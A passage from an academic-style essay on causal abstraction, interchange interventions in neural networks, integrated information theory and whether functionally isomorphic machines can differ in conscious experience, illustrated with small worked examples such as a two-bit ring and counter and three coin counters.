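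A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that gives its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces one or more of these functions with constants and leaves the rest unchanged. Most work in this area assumes that no variable affects itself through a loop. The ring contains a loop, but we can unroll it by using a separate variable for each bit at each step. For example, x at step 1 then depends on y at step 0.

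### When a local change is not local

We saw from the parity reading of the two switches that flipping only the counter's upper bit means flipping both bits of the ring. Setting a bit to a chosen value is even harder to translate to the ring. The table shows what happens when we set the counter's upper bit to 0.

| Ring state | Partner in the counter | Counter with upper bit set to 0 | Ring state needed to match |
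|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 10 | 01 | 01 | 10 |
| 11 | 10 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 11 | 01 | 10 |

The ring's second bit must always end at 0, but its first bit must end at 0 in two rows and at 1 in the other two, so we cannot make the matching change without first looking at the ring's state. The same is true if we set the counter's lower bit to 0, because we must then set the ring's first bit to match its second.

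An experimenter who knew nothing about the pairing could tell the machines apart by holding one bit fixed. If we hold either bit of the ring, the other takes a fixed value at the next step and keeps it, so the machine stops changing. If we hold the counter's upper bit, the lower bit keeps alternating.

### Causal abstraction

To compare a detailed model L with a simpler model H, we need a map τ from the states of L to the states of H and a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. The maps must satisfy

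τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i) for every allowed intervention i.

H is a causal abstraction of L, in a broad sense, if intervening on L and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on H. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, this condition covers only undisturbed runs.

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition of this kind in 2017. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that it is too permissive if we can freely choose the allowed interventions and ω. In their example, two models each have two binary variables. In the first, X₂ copies X₁, and in the second, outside conditions set each variable separately. If we allow only interventions on X₁ in the first model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second, both models always end up at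 00 or 11. Each then counts as a transformation of the other, although X₁ affects X₂ only in the first. Beckers and Halpern also show that two completely unrelated models can match if we allow no real interventions and consider a single set of outside conditions, a weakness that Putnam's mapping for the rock shared.

Their solution is to let τ determine ω. An intervention on L fixes some variables and leaves the others free, so it is compatible with a set of states. It corresponds to an intervention on H only if τ maps this set exactly onto the states compatible with fixing some of H's variables. For example, setting the ring's first bit to 0 allows the states 00 and 01, which τ maps to the counter states 00 and 11. No way of fixing the counter's bits allows exactly those two states, so the intervention has no counterpart. Conversely, no intervention on the ring corresponds to setting only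 the counter's lower bit.

Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction "strong" if every possible intervention on H has a counterpart in L. The pairing of the ring and the counter fails this test. A *constructive* abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each variable of H also has its own separate group of variables in L. If zᵢ stands for the values in group i, the map has the form

τ(v) = (τ₁(z₁), …, τₙ(zₙ)).

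L may also have variables that correspond to nothing in H. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls this the strongest notion of abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's work, and perhaps the paradigmatic one.

Not every intervention on L needs a counterpart. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and the simpler model records only each group's total. Fixing all the votes in a group corresponds to fixing its total, but it is unclear what fixing one person's vote would correspond to, because the total still depends on the other 32.

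The maps τᵢ play the same role as the maps fᵢ in Chalmers's definition of implementation, with separate groups of variables in place of separate physical regions. This avoids one problem with regions, because two signals at different frequencies on one wire can count as separate variables. But the definition of constructive abstraction takes the list of variables for L as given. If we described the two-switch ring by "position of the second switch" and "parity of the two switches", the counter would be a constructive abstraction of it. Chalmers required separate regions in order to rule out such descriptions.

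### Copying a value from one run into another

Researchers can seldom set one chosen part of a brain to an exact value. In an artificial neural network, however, they can read and overwrite the activity of every unit, and they use causal abstraction to test which algorithm the network follows. These studies are useful here because they apply the component test to systems far larger than the ring. They are about computation, and a good match between a network and an algorithm is not evidence that the network has experiences.

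One common task presents two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes two variables, B₁ for whether the left pair matches and B₂ for whether the right pair matches, and then compares them. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small hand-built network for which this algorithm is a constructive abstraction. One unit is active when the left pair's first number is larger, and another when its second number is larger. Both units are zero exactly when the numbers are equal, so together they correspond to B₁. Two other units correspond to B₂ in the same way.

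Researchers test such a match with interchange interventions, as defined in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026). They run the network on a "source" input and record the activity at the place that supposedly holds B₁. They then run it on a "base" input and replace the activity at that place with what they recorded. Finally, they compare the network's answer with the one the algorithm gives when they copy B₁'s value from its source run into its base run.

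| Run | Left pair | Right pair | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A and A, B and C | match | no match | no |
| Source: D and E, F and F | no match | match | no |
| Base, with B₁ copied from the source | no match | no match | yes |

The answer is "no" in both ordinary runs. If copying the activity changes the network's answer to "yes", that is evidence that the activity carries the result for the left pair. If it carried the source's final answer, the network would still answer "no". The attempt to implement a CSA with a separate memory for each component also failed when parts of different runs were recombined in this way.

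Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. Asiaee (2026) describes it in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* as a graded measure of how faithful a proposed match is. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50 percent.

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues trained a small language model to work out "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each letter stands for a simple comparison, and it answered 99.7 percent of test cases correctly. In swap tests, activity at one place in its seventh layer matched the final answer with about 78 percent accuracy. They then sorted the inputs into groups within which the swaps nearly always worked. In one of these groups, "o₁ and o₂" was always false, so the correct answer was simply o₃. Activity that tracked only o₃ could therefore be mistaken for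 the final answer on those inputs.

### Components as directions

A trained network often spreads a variable over many units, each of which also helps to carry other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that an earlier study found no constructive abstraction of a network trained on the two-pair task when each component had to be a set of units. The researchers found a match once they let a component be a direction in activity space.

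Activity space has one axis for each unit, so the activities of two units give a point in a plane. Suppose this point is (3, 1) in the base run and (2, 4) in the source run. We can also describe each point by the sum and difference of the two activities, which are 4 and 2 for the base and 6 and −2 for the source. If we copy only the difference from source to base, the base has a sum of 4 and a difference of −2, which changes the activities of both units, from (3, 1) to (1, 3).

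Li and colleagues explain that distributed alignment search looks for suitable directions automatically. It rotates the axes, swaps the values along the chosen directions, rotates back, and lets the network finish its run. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's as often as possible, without changing the network or the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard use "translation" for any one-to-one change of variables, including a rotation. In their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system. Whether a system implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations we permit. If we permit all of them, we admit virtual memory, but also the false match between the ring and the counter.

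Their own example is a second circuit for the two-pair task. Its variable D₁ records whether the left pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit depends on D₁. Another variable, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. A translation turns this circuit into the original one, in which B₁ does affect the answer. Under this translation, setting B₁ to 1 corresponds to setting D₁ to 1 and giving D₂ a new rule that depends only on the right pair.

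### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what follows if we permit every translation. They use the term "alignment map" for a one-to-one change of variables within each layer of a network. With no further limits on these maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. All finite strings of text meet this condition.
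2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
3. From every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

The theorem covers only algorithms without loops or randomness, and it concerns only interventions that copy values from other runs.

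The proof relies on there being uncountably many real numbers but only countably many inputs. Only countably many activity patterns can arise in a layer before anyone intervenes there, so Sutter and colleagues can choose new variables that each identify the whole pattern. The variable assigned to B₁ then contains the value of B₁, along with everything else about the run. An interchange intervention combines such variables from different runs. If the resulting combination could not have arisen without the intervention, the alignment map can still map it to any unused activity pattern. Sutter and colleagues choose a pattern that makes the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer. Assumption 3 guarantees that such a pattern exists.

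Chalmers's growing records work in much the same way, but they soon become impossibly large. A unit whose activity is a real number avoids that problem, because one real number can encode any amount of information. Actual computers store only a limited number of digits, so the theorem describes an idealized network.

### Matches with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be learned. They compared maps that leave the units as they are, linear maps that amount to rotations, and non-linear maps that are themselves neural networks. On the two-pair task, they used a network with three layers of 16 units. The match with the algorithm that computes B₁ and B₂ became much worse in the third layer with linear maps, but was almost perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The most complex maps scored more than 80 percent even when the network's connections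 were still random.

The most informative test used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. Let p, q and r stand for whether each of three pairs matches. The formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow the first formula's steps in its second layer. In that layer, linear maps gave the correct algorithm a perfect score and the other about 75 percent. For a network trained on the second formula, the wrong algorithm scored about 65 percent. With non-linear maps, the gap almost vanished for the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly on the second. A powerful enough map therefore hid a difference in organization that the researchers had trained into the networks.

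They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet with non-linear maps, randomly initialized models of every size matched the algorithm with 100 percent accuracy. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training. The score for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

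The theorem does not predict these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task, which a random network does not. The results also depended on whether the test reused the names the map was trained on. With new names, even complex maps failed on the random version of the largest model. On the trained version, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well.

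### Which maps to allow

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how networks encode information. They suggest using linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant variables are encoded linearly. But linear maps cannot be the general rule, since some networks appear to use other encodings. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, though they know of no causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

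Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and call it a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. They are still inclined to count any match under translation as an implementation, because it gives us real control over the system. For any intervention on the algorithm, we can use the map to find the change to the network that produces the corresponding result. But they deny that every implementation explains how the system works. A good explanation should let us predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further learning, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. For instance, if we know how a model checks whether a price lies between two numbers, we should be able to predict how it will handle prices in another currency.

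They also stress that the maps were hard to find, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is true of only one algorithm for the two-pair task, the one that begins by copying the first object. Its score stayed near 50 percent with all three kinds of map. In a follow-up test, a non-linear map fitted 1,000 training examples with more than 99 percent accuracy but reached no more than 55 percent on 1.28 million. For the other algorithms, maps of the same kind scored almost perfectly on new examples.

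The experiment with new names supports the emphasis on prediction, because it distinguished the trained model from the random one even when the maps were non-linear. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) takes a division of variables into groups as given and investigates which changes of representation preserve every constructive abstraction based on those groups. We still have to decide which division to start from.

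Prediction helps less with the ring and the counter, because the pairing between them already covers all four states and leaves no new inputs on which it could fail. We can also use the pairing to imitate any intervention on the counter, as long as we may look at the ring's state before we act. To reject the pairing, we have to require that setting one component of the counter correspond to setting one fixed part of the ring, whatever state the ring is in. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the system, the task and the purpose of the explanation. That is reasonable for a theory of explanation, but if sameness of experience depends on a component match, the restriction cannot depend on what we want explained.

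## Integrated information theory and the simulation of one system by another

If experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, a theory of experience has to identify those parts in a way that doesn't depend on what anyone wants to explain. Integrated information theory (IIT), introduced by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi in 2004, is the most developed attempt to do this. On this theory, the dependencies among a system's components determine whether it is conscious and what its experience is like.

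*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) starts from a set of units and a table that gives the probability of each unit's next value for every state the units could be set to. Nothing else about the units' physical nature enters the calculation. For a deterministic machine, the table contains the same information as the update rules of a CSA. Two systems that match component by component therefore get the same result if they are in corresponding states, whatever they are made of. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accordingly allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense. Defenders of the theory can agree with Chalmers up to this point, but they disagree with him about ordinary computers.

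### Cutting connections and measuring the loss

The calculation measures how far a system's current state determines its own previous and next states, and how much of this depends on the connections between its parts. Suppose the ring is in state 10, so that its next state is certain to be 11. We now cut the connection from x to y and give y random input instead. The next value of x is still 1, but y is equally likely to become 0 or 1, so the probability of 11 falls to ½. If p is the probability in the intact system and p′ the probability after the cut, the loss is

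p × log₂(p / p′) = 1 × log₂(1 / ½) = 1.

The unit of this measure is the "ibit". Cutting the connection from y to x causes the same loss, and so do the corresponding cuts when we calculate how the current state constrains the previous one.

In the counter, a cut from x to y makes no difference, because x does not affect y. The theory measures a system's integrated information, φₛ, at its weakest division, after adjusting for how many connections each division could affect. φₛ is zero for the counter and positive for the ring. On this theory, the ring is a single entity and the counter is just two bits, although their transition graphs are the same.

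Several overlapping sets of units can each have a positive φₛ. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, only the one with the highest value, called a "complex", can be conscious. The same rule is supposed to settle how large the units are, how long a time step lasts and which differences between states count.

The next stage examines every subset of the complex. A subset contributes a "distinction" if it has a cause and an effect within the complex and we cannot divide either without loss. When the ring is in state 10, x = 1 implies that y was 0 and will be 1, while y = 0 implies that x was 0 and will be 1, which gives two distinctions. The pair does not contribute a third, because the two bits together determine only what they determine separately. A "relation" arises when causes or effects concern the same unit in the same state. The distinctions and relations make up the cause-effect structure,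 which the theory identifies with the quality of an experience. Φ is the sum of their integrated information and corresponds to the quantity of the experience.

Each of the ring's distinctions is worth 1 ibit and there are no relations, so its Φ is 2. The machine that swaps its bits has the same two arrows in its dependency graph. But when it is in state 10, x = 1 implies that y was 1 and will be 1, so the cause and effect agree and form a relation. The cause and effect of y also agree and form a relation. Each relation adds 1 ibit, which brings Φ to 4. Φ therefore depends on the update rules as well as the dependency graph.

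In larger systems, Φ can depend heavily on the wiring. The 2023 journal version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* analyzes two six-unit networks in the same state. In one, the units form a ring, each copying the one before it, and Φ is 7.65 ibits. In the other, the units form a lattice of varied, overlapping connections that yields 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations, and Φ is 11,452 ibits.

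### Three coin counters

The paper's most relevant demonstration here uses three systems with the same transition graph. Each has three binary units, A, B and C, and acts as a tollbooth that opens its gate for every eighth coin. A coin moves the system one step around a cycle of eight total states, and without a coin the system stays in the same state. The three systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, and their total states correspond one-to-one. They differ in how their units affect one another, and so in which combination of unit values corresponds to each position in the cycle.

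The first three states are nevertheless the same in all three systems: 000, 100 and 010. The paper analyzes each system in state 100.

| System | Connections among the units | φₛ | Distinctions | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Influence runs from every unit to every other, directly or indirectly | 2 | 6 of a possible 7 | 21.01 |
| Second | Influence runs from every unit to every other, directly or indirectly | 2 | Fewer than 6 | 3.64 |
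| Third | A affects B and C, with no influence back to A | 0 | None as a whole | Splits into three complexes, each with low Φ |

The entries for the connections in the first two systems follow from their nonzero φₛ. If some group of units received no influence from the rest, cutting the connections into that group would change nothing, and φₛ would be zero. A three-bit binary counter, written with its lowest bit first, fits the description of the third system, and its lowest bit alternates regardless of the other two.

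The first two systems are equally integrated as wholes, but Φ is almost six times as high in the first. At the moment of comparison, each has just been in 000, is in 100 and will go to 010 with the next coin. The difference comes entirely from how the units would respond if some of them had other values. According to the theory, the three systems therefore differ in experience.

This conclusion assumes that the theory is correct. The calculation proves that the transition graph does not determine Φ, but it gives no independent reason to think that the graph does not determine experience. Someone who believed that whole-state transitions determine experience could accept every number in the table and conclude that Φ does not measure consciousness.

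*Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* gives an older, less carefully matched example, in which four elements count in binary from 0 to 15. In one version the elements interact. In the other, each repeats its own pattern, uninfluenced by the others, and φ is always zero. But the isolated elements need memories, up to eight time steps long for the slowest, and they count in order only if they start correctly. They match one run of the counter, much as two separate clocks can match one run of the ring. The coin counters have no hidden memories, so their whole transition tables agree.

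The older example also shows that whether a machine counts as integrated can depend on the version of the theory. Under the earlier measure, the interacting counter had a φ of 4 or 0.19 bits, depending on its state. In IIT 4.0, a cut can remove influence in just one direction. Nothing affects the counter's lowest bit except that bit itself, so the counter's φₛ is zero.

### Exchanging a part for its equivalent

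Albantakis and Tononi (2019), in *Causal Composition*, analyzed every three-bit machine that runs through its eight states in a single cycle. A simplified measure of integration varied among these machines and was zero for some. They also compared reversible machines with versions that run backwards. In more than half of the pairs, the two differed in integration or in how much information their parts carried about one another.

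They also give an argument that does not depend on IIT. In their example, an "agent" of three bits is connected to a one-bit environment, and the four bits together cycle through all 16 states. If we replace the agent with another three-bit machine that has the same transition graph, but leave the environment and its connections alone, the joint system will usually behave differently. This is because the environment responds to particular bits, and those bits now change in a different order. To restore the original cycle, we would have to change the environment too.

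Relabeling all 16 states at once preserves the cycle but can destroy the agent. In one example, bit B alternates between 0 and 1, unaffected by the other bits, so the three bits no longer form a separate system that interacts with its surroundings. A whole-state isomorphism between two complete systems therefore does not guarantee any match between the smaller systems they contain. This matters if the conscious system is a person or a brain, since neither is a complete, isolated system. A functionalist could accept this reason for looking at components without accepting any claims about Φ.

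### A computer of 117 gates

A conventional computer stores its program in memory along with its data, and loading a different program lets the same hardware simulate a different system. *Consciousness* (2014) considers a computer that simulates a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. Its first argument is that a simulation is only virtual. Simulating a giant star, for example, does not bend space-time around the machine. But the computer is a real object, so we still need to determine whether its hardware is conscious. The paper suggests that the hardware would probably break up into many tiny complexes, because each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others, and that these complexes would exist at the very fast time scale of the computer's clock.

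Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested this idea on systems small enough to analyze. In each pair they studied, a basic stored-program computer simulates another system with full functional equivalence, and both are made of simple Boolean units. They applied the theory's principles to both systems. In one such pair, described in *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the simulated system has four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, and the computer has 117.

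The target system's four gates form a single complex, but the computer as a whole has φ = 0 and breaks up into small pieces, whose cause-effect structures are mostly trivial and unlike the target's. These structures would be the same whichever system the computer was simulating, because a new program in a stored-program machine changes the values in memory but does not rewire the gates. Findlay and colleagues conclude from this that functional equivalence does not guarantee the same experience, and that this holds whatever the simulated system does.

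The computer has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ possible total states, far too many to list. But proving that it is not integrated as a whole requires only one division that loses no information, though finding the complexes inside it takes more work.

Findlay and colleagues extend the conclusion to people, writing that, according to IIT, a digital computer could simulate our behavior, and possibly even our neurons, without having our experience. This assumes that larger computers resemble the small one in the relevant respects. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, states the claim more cautiously, as what computers "typically" do. The result also doesn't cover every electronic machine, because a chip with a separate physical unit for each neuron, connected as the neurons are, could have the brain's cause-effect structure.

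*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that if integrated information theory is right, functionalism about consciousness is false. Chalmers's version of functionalism requires the same causal topology, so whether the theory contradicts it depends on whether the computer shares the causal topology of the system it simulates.

### Memory cells linked by a processor

Chalmers thinks that a detailed enough simulation of a brain would have experience. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he describes a computer that simulates a brain neuron by neuron. Each neuron has its own memory location, where a voltage represents its state. The processor reads these voltages and uses them to change others, so the pattern of causation among the memory locations mirrors the pattern among the neurons. Chalmers thinks this physical pattern, not the symbols in the program, would give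 rise to experience. He answers the example of the star by saying that gravity depends on more than causal topology. If experience depends only on causal topology, simulating the right topology reproduces the experience.

A very small computer illustrates the disagreement. It has two memory cells, X and Y, and one register, R, which holds a value temporarily. To simulate the ring, its program repeats three instructions, one per tick. Suppose X starts at 1, and Y and R start at 0.

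| Tick | Instruction | Influence between parts | X | Y | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Copy X into R | X affects R | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Set X to the opposite of Y | Y affects X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Copy R into Y | R affects Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cells have gone from 10 to 11, as the ring requires, and the other three starting states also give the right results. The initial value of R does not affect the result, because the first instruction overwrites it.

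We first treat a round of three ticks as one step. If we flip X at the start of a round, only Y differs at the end, and if we flip Y, only X differs. These two dependencies are the ring's two arrows. X and Y occupy separate regions, we can set them independently, and they follow the ring's update rules from every starting state. On Chalmers's definition, the computer therefore implements the ring as a CSA, with R as part of the connection between the two components.

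The result is different if we take one tick as the step. At each tick, only one part affects another, with no effect in the other direction. At the first tick, for example, X affects R, but R affects nothing. With the current instruction held fixed, any set of two or three parts can be divided by a cut that makes no difference, so its φₛ is zero. φₛ is still zero if we include the device that keeps track of the instructions, since it affects the other parts but none of them affects it.

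### Which parts, and at what time step?

Chalmers and the defenders of IIT disagree about which description of this computer determines experience, even if they agree about how it would respond to any intervention.

Chalmers allows us to choose the parts and the time step, provided that the resulting description satisfies his conditions. A memory cell can stand for a neuron even though it contains many transistors, and a round of calculation can stand for a millisecond of brain activity even if it takes an hour. Other descriptions of the same hardware may also satisfy the conditions, which Chalmers accepts. (If an operating system moves the values around in memory, we also have to decide whether the components have stayed the same.)

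IIT's exclusion postulate allows only one description of any given piece of hardware, the one with the highest integrated information. This solves a problem that Chalmers's account leaves open, since he has to accept both of the automata that the three-level device implements.

The postulate does not favor short time steps as such. In the three-tick description, cells X and Y have the ring's connections and a positive φₛ. At one tick, each cell also has some integrated information of its own whenever it keeps its value. To apply the theory, we have to compare these descriptions and any others it allows. A calculation for single gates and single ticks would therefore not be enough to rule out consciousness in a computer, because a coarser description might score higher.

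The role of the shared processor is harder to settle by definition. Chalmers can regard a processor as an elaborate link, since replacing the links between parts can preserve causal topology. A nerve fiber connects the same two neurons all the time, whereas the processor connects many pairs of cells in turn, and only because of its program. With a different program, the same cells would depend on each other differently. This doesn't make the processor's connections unreal, because connections between neurons also change as people learn, and they are real while they last. However, the connections in the computer exist only over a whole round, so whether they count for experience depends on why one time step should matter more than another.

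Defenders of IIT answer by appealing to the nature of experience. They hold that each experience is definite, with no overlapping experience that contains a little more or a little less, and they infer that its physical basis must be definite too. Their answer depends on both this premise and the step from it to maximal integration. The computer and the system it simulates behave alike, so their behavior cannot help settle whether the answer is right. This is one reason critics question whether the theory is testable.

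### A functional structure that forgets its parts

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, published in June 2026, defend the possibility of simulated consciousness in a different way from Chalmers. Like the defenders of IIT, they want a structure that belongs to the system itself and does not depend on an observer's labels. In earlier work, they proposed a "canonical functional structure". Two states x and y of a system count as the same if they lead to the same output after every possible sequence of future inputs:

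x ~ y if and only if o(δ*(x, w)) = o(δ*(y, w)) for every input sequence w.

Here δ*(x, w) is the state that the system reaches from x after receiving w, and o gives the system's output. Merging equivalent states yields a quotient, the kind of simpler machine that Chalmers used in his argument about FSAs and behaviorism. Systems with the same input-output behavior have the same quotient.

This structure does not keep the components, because neither the definition nor the merged states refer to any parts. In each of the three coin counters, no states merge, because a different number of coins will open the gate from each of the eight states. The quotient is therefore the cycle of eight total states that the three systems share, and it omits the connections that gave them such different values of Φ. In other cases, such as the prime tester that always outputs zero, the quotient also loses part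 of the transition graph.

Kanai and Ma recognize this limitation. In their new paper, they treat the older structure as a special case and add a "mechanism-enriched" one. They specify a family of interventions, such as setting one internal variable to 0, and a family of readouts, which record the values of internal variables as well as outputs. Two states now count as the same only if every readout would give the same results over time after every intervention and every sequence of inputs.

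Their example is a target system with two bits, an input u and the rule

(x, y) → (y, x xor u).

The output is x. A device with two registers that follow this rule also matches the target under interventions. For instance, clamping the register for y changes later behavior in the same way as clamping y in the target. A table that stores the correct output for every input history has the same canonical functional structure. But unless the table physically contains something that behaves like y, there is nothing to clamp, so the table fails the stricter test.

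The enriched structure keeps information about the components in its list of permitted interventions and readouts. Once the readouts include every bit, no two states merge, so the quotient has the same states as the original machine. If we may set only single bits, the ring and the counter have different enriched structures. The two machines match again if we may also treat parity as a variable of the ring and set it while holding the second bit fixed.

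Kanai and Ma therefore require that the interventions and the grouping of states belong to the system's own organization. Among their conditions, physical processes must support the transitions, interventions must have systematic effects, and a group of states, together with the input and the intervention, must determine the next group. In the small computer, this last condition excludes X and Y alone at a single tick, because the third instruction depends on R, but allows them over a full round. It does not clearly exclude parity in the ring, where the second bit and the parity together determine their own next values.

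They also prove that a simulation which realizes the same enriched structure as a brain has the same conscious properties, provided that those properties depend only on such structure. As they acknowledge, this follows almost immediately from the definitions. The result does not show that any existing computer realizes the same enriched structure as a brain. Whether a stored-program computer does so depends on how its hardware and the simulated system are organized.

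In reply to IIT, they argue that analyzing a computer as a collection of hardware elements already reflects an outside view of it. The system's own units might be combinations of those elements, such as mixtures of several variables. And without the exclusion postulate, a simulation could have experience at its own coarse grain, whatever is true of the transistors. They argue that IIT's conclusion against simulations depends on this postulate, though they do not claim that it is false.

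The second half of this reply applies to the small computer, where the ring's dependencies are present over three ticks but not over one. The first half is risky for anyone who thinks components matter. Parity is a mixture of two variables. Suppose we could use any one-to-one mixture as a unit, and then chose the description with the highest integrated information. We could describe the counter in the ring's variables, and its φₛ would no longer be zero. In general, any two machines with the same transition graph would allow the same set of descriptions, and therefore have the same maximum. IIT can distinguish the three coin counters only if some physical fact limits which units we may use.

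### Real hardware has no ready-made units

The examples in this literature begin with units whose states and time steps are already defined. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, consider applying the theory to a patch of ordinary matter. The result depends on how we divide the patch into components, how much time separates one state from the next and what we count as a component's state. For instance, a component could be a neuron whose state is whether it is firing, or a group of neurons whose state is the number of spikes it produces in some interval. In principle, the theory uses the choices that maximize integrated information.

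Nobody has carried out this search. Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and note that nobody has computed it for one. Researchers have calculated related quantities from brain data, but better measurements would not bring these proxies closer to the true value of Φ. Modern physics also describes matter in terms of continuous fields, which are not divided into units. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the theory would have to be reformulated in terms of fields to fit with modern physics.

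These criticisms do not affect the comparison of the coin counters, because that example specifies the units and the time step. They matter much more for the 117-gate computer. It has φ = 0 as an abstract network of gates, but a physical computer is also a collection of transistors, voltages and electrons, with many possible time steps. If the theory does not yet assign a definite value of Φ to such an object, it does not yet determine whether a real computer running a brain simulation is conscious. The argument from low connectivity makes it plausible within the theory that such a computer is not conscious, but that argument is not a calculation of Φ.

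Barrett and colleagues consider the exclusion axiom, which describes experience as definite, a reasonable assumption, but one that is not obvious from introspection, unlike the theory's other axioms. The case against simulations therefore depends on the theory's least secure axiom, because it uses exclusion to discard coarser descriptions.

The experimental evidence does not yet compensate for this. In studies that IIT inspired, researchers stimulated people's brains with magnetic pulses and recorded the electrical response. The response was more varied and spread further in conscious people than in people under anesthesia or in deep sleep. Measuring this difference has proved useful for assessing patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues count the results as support for a link between consciousness and integration, but note that weaker versions of the theory, and arguably rival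 theories, predict the same results. The experiments also compare human brains in different conditions, rather than two systems with the same transitions and different connections, the case about which IIT makes its most distinctive claim about components.

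## Machines with the same transitions but no feedback, and the argument from testability

The three coin counters behave alike, but integrated information theory assigns them different experiences. Jake Hanson and Sara Walker use cases like this to argue against the theory. They build pairs of machines that share a transition graph, one with feedback among its components and one without, and ask what evidence could show that the two differ in experience. The argument applies to any theory on which isomorphic machines can have different experiences.

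### Grouping states that move together

To remove the feedback from a machine, we look for groups of states that move together. Suppose we divide all the states into non-overlapping blocks. The division is a "preserved partition" if the states in each block all lead into a single block, which may be the same one. We can then work out the machine's next block from its current block, without knowing its exact state.

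The ring has a preserved partition with two blocks, one containing 00 and 11 and the other containing 10 and 01. The ring always moves from one block to the other, so a bit that records the current block alternates. Labeling the states with this bit and the ring's y gives the counter, which has no arrow from its upper bit to its lower one.

*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* extends this to larger machines. For a machine with n bits, we need a nested series of n preserved partitions, each of which splits every block of the previous one in half. The first bit of a state's new label records which half of all the states it belongs to, the next bit records which half of that half, and so on until every state has its own label. Because each partition is preserved, the first k bits of the current label determine the first k bits of the next one. No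 bit depends on a later bit, so the new machine is feed-forward, and it has as many bits and states as the original.

Hanson and Walker's smallest example starts from machine A's rule, (x and y, x or y). One block of states contains 00 and 11, and the other contains 01 and 10.

| State in A | Next state in A | Block | New label | New label of next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 0 | 00 | 00 |
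| 11 | 11 | 0 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 01 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The new machine's first bit is the parity of A's two bits, and its second bit is A's second bit. In the last two columns, the first bit never changes and the second becomes 1 if either bit is 1, so the new machine follows the rule (x, x or y). Its second bit has no effect on its first, whereas in A each bit affects the other.

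### Three pairs of machines

Their three-bit example has two "xnor" gates and one "xor" gate. If each gate reads the other two bits, the rule is

(x, y, z) → (y xnor z, x xnor z, x xor y).

We can relabel each state (x, y, z) as (y xor z, x xor y, z). In terms of the new bits, the rule becomes

(x, y, z) → (not x, y, y).

The first bit now alternates, the second never changes, and the third copies the second. The new machine has only one arrow between different bits, compared with six in the original.

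Hanson and Walker (2020) designed two circuits for a tollbooth that opens after eight coins. They chose the labels for one circuit at random and derived the labels for the other from nested halvings.

| Coins received | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

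The circuit without feedback counts in binary, with the lowest bit written first. In the other circuit, every bit depends on all three bits. Both circuits use 000 for the state that opens the gate, so an engineer could swap them without rewiring the barrier.

Hanson and Walker used the 2014 version of IIT, in which a system without feedback always has a Φ of zero.

| Machine with feedback | Its Φ | Isomorphic machine without feedback | Its Φ |
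|---|---|---|---|
| (x and y, x or y) | Above 0 in all four states | (x, x or y) | 0 |
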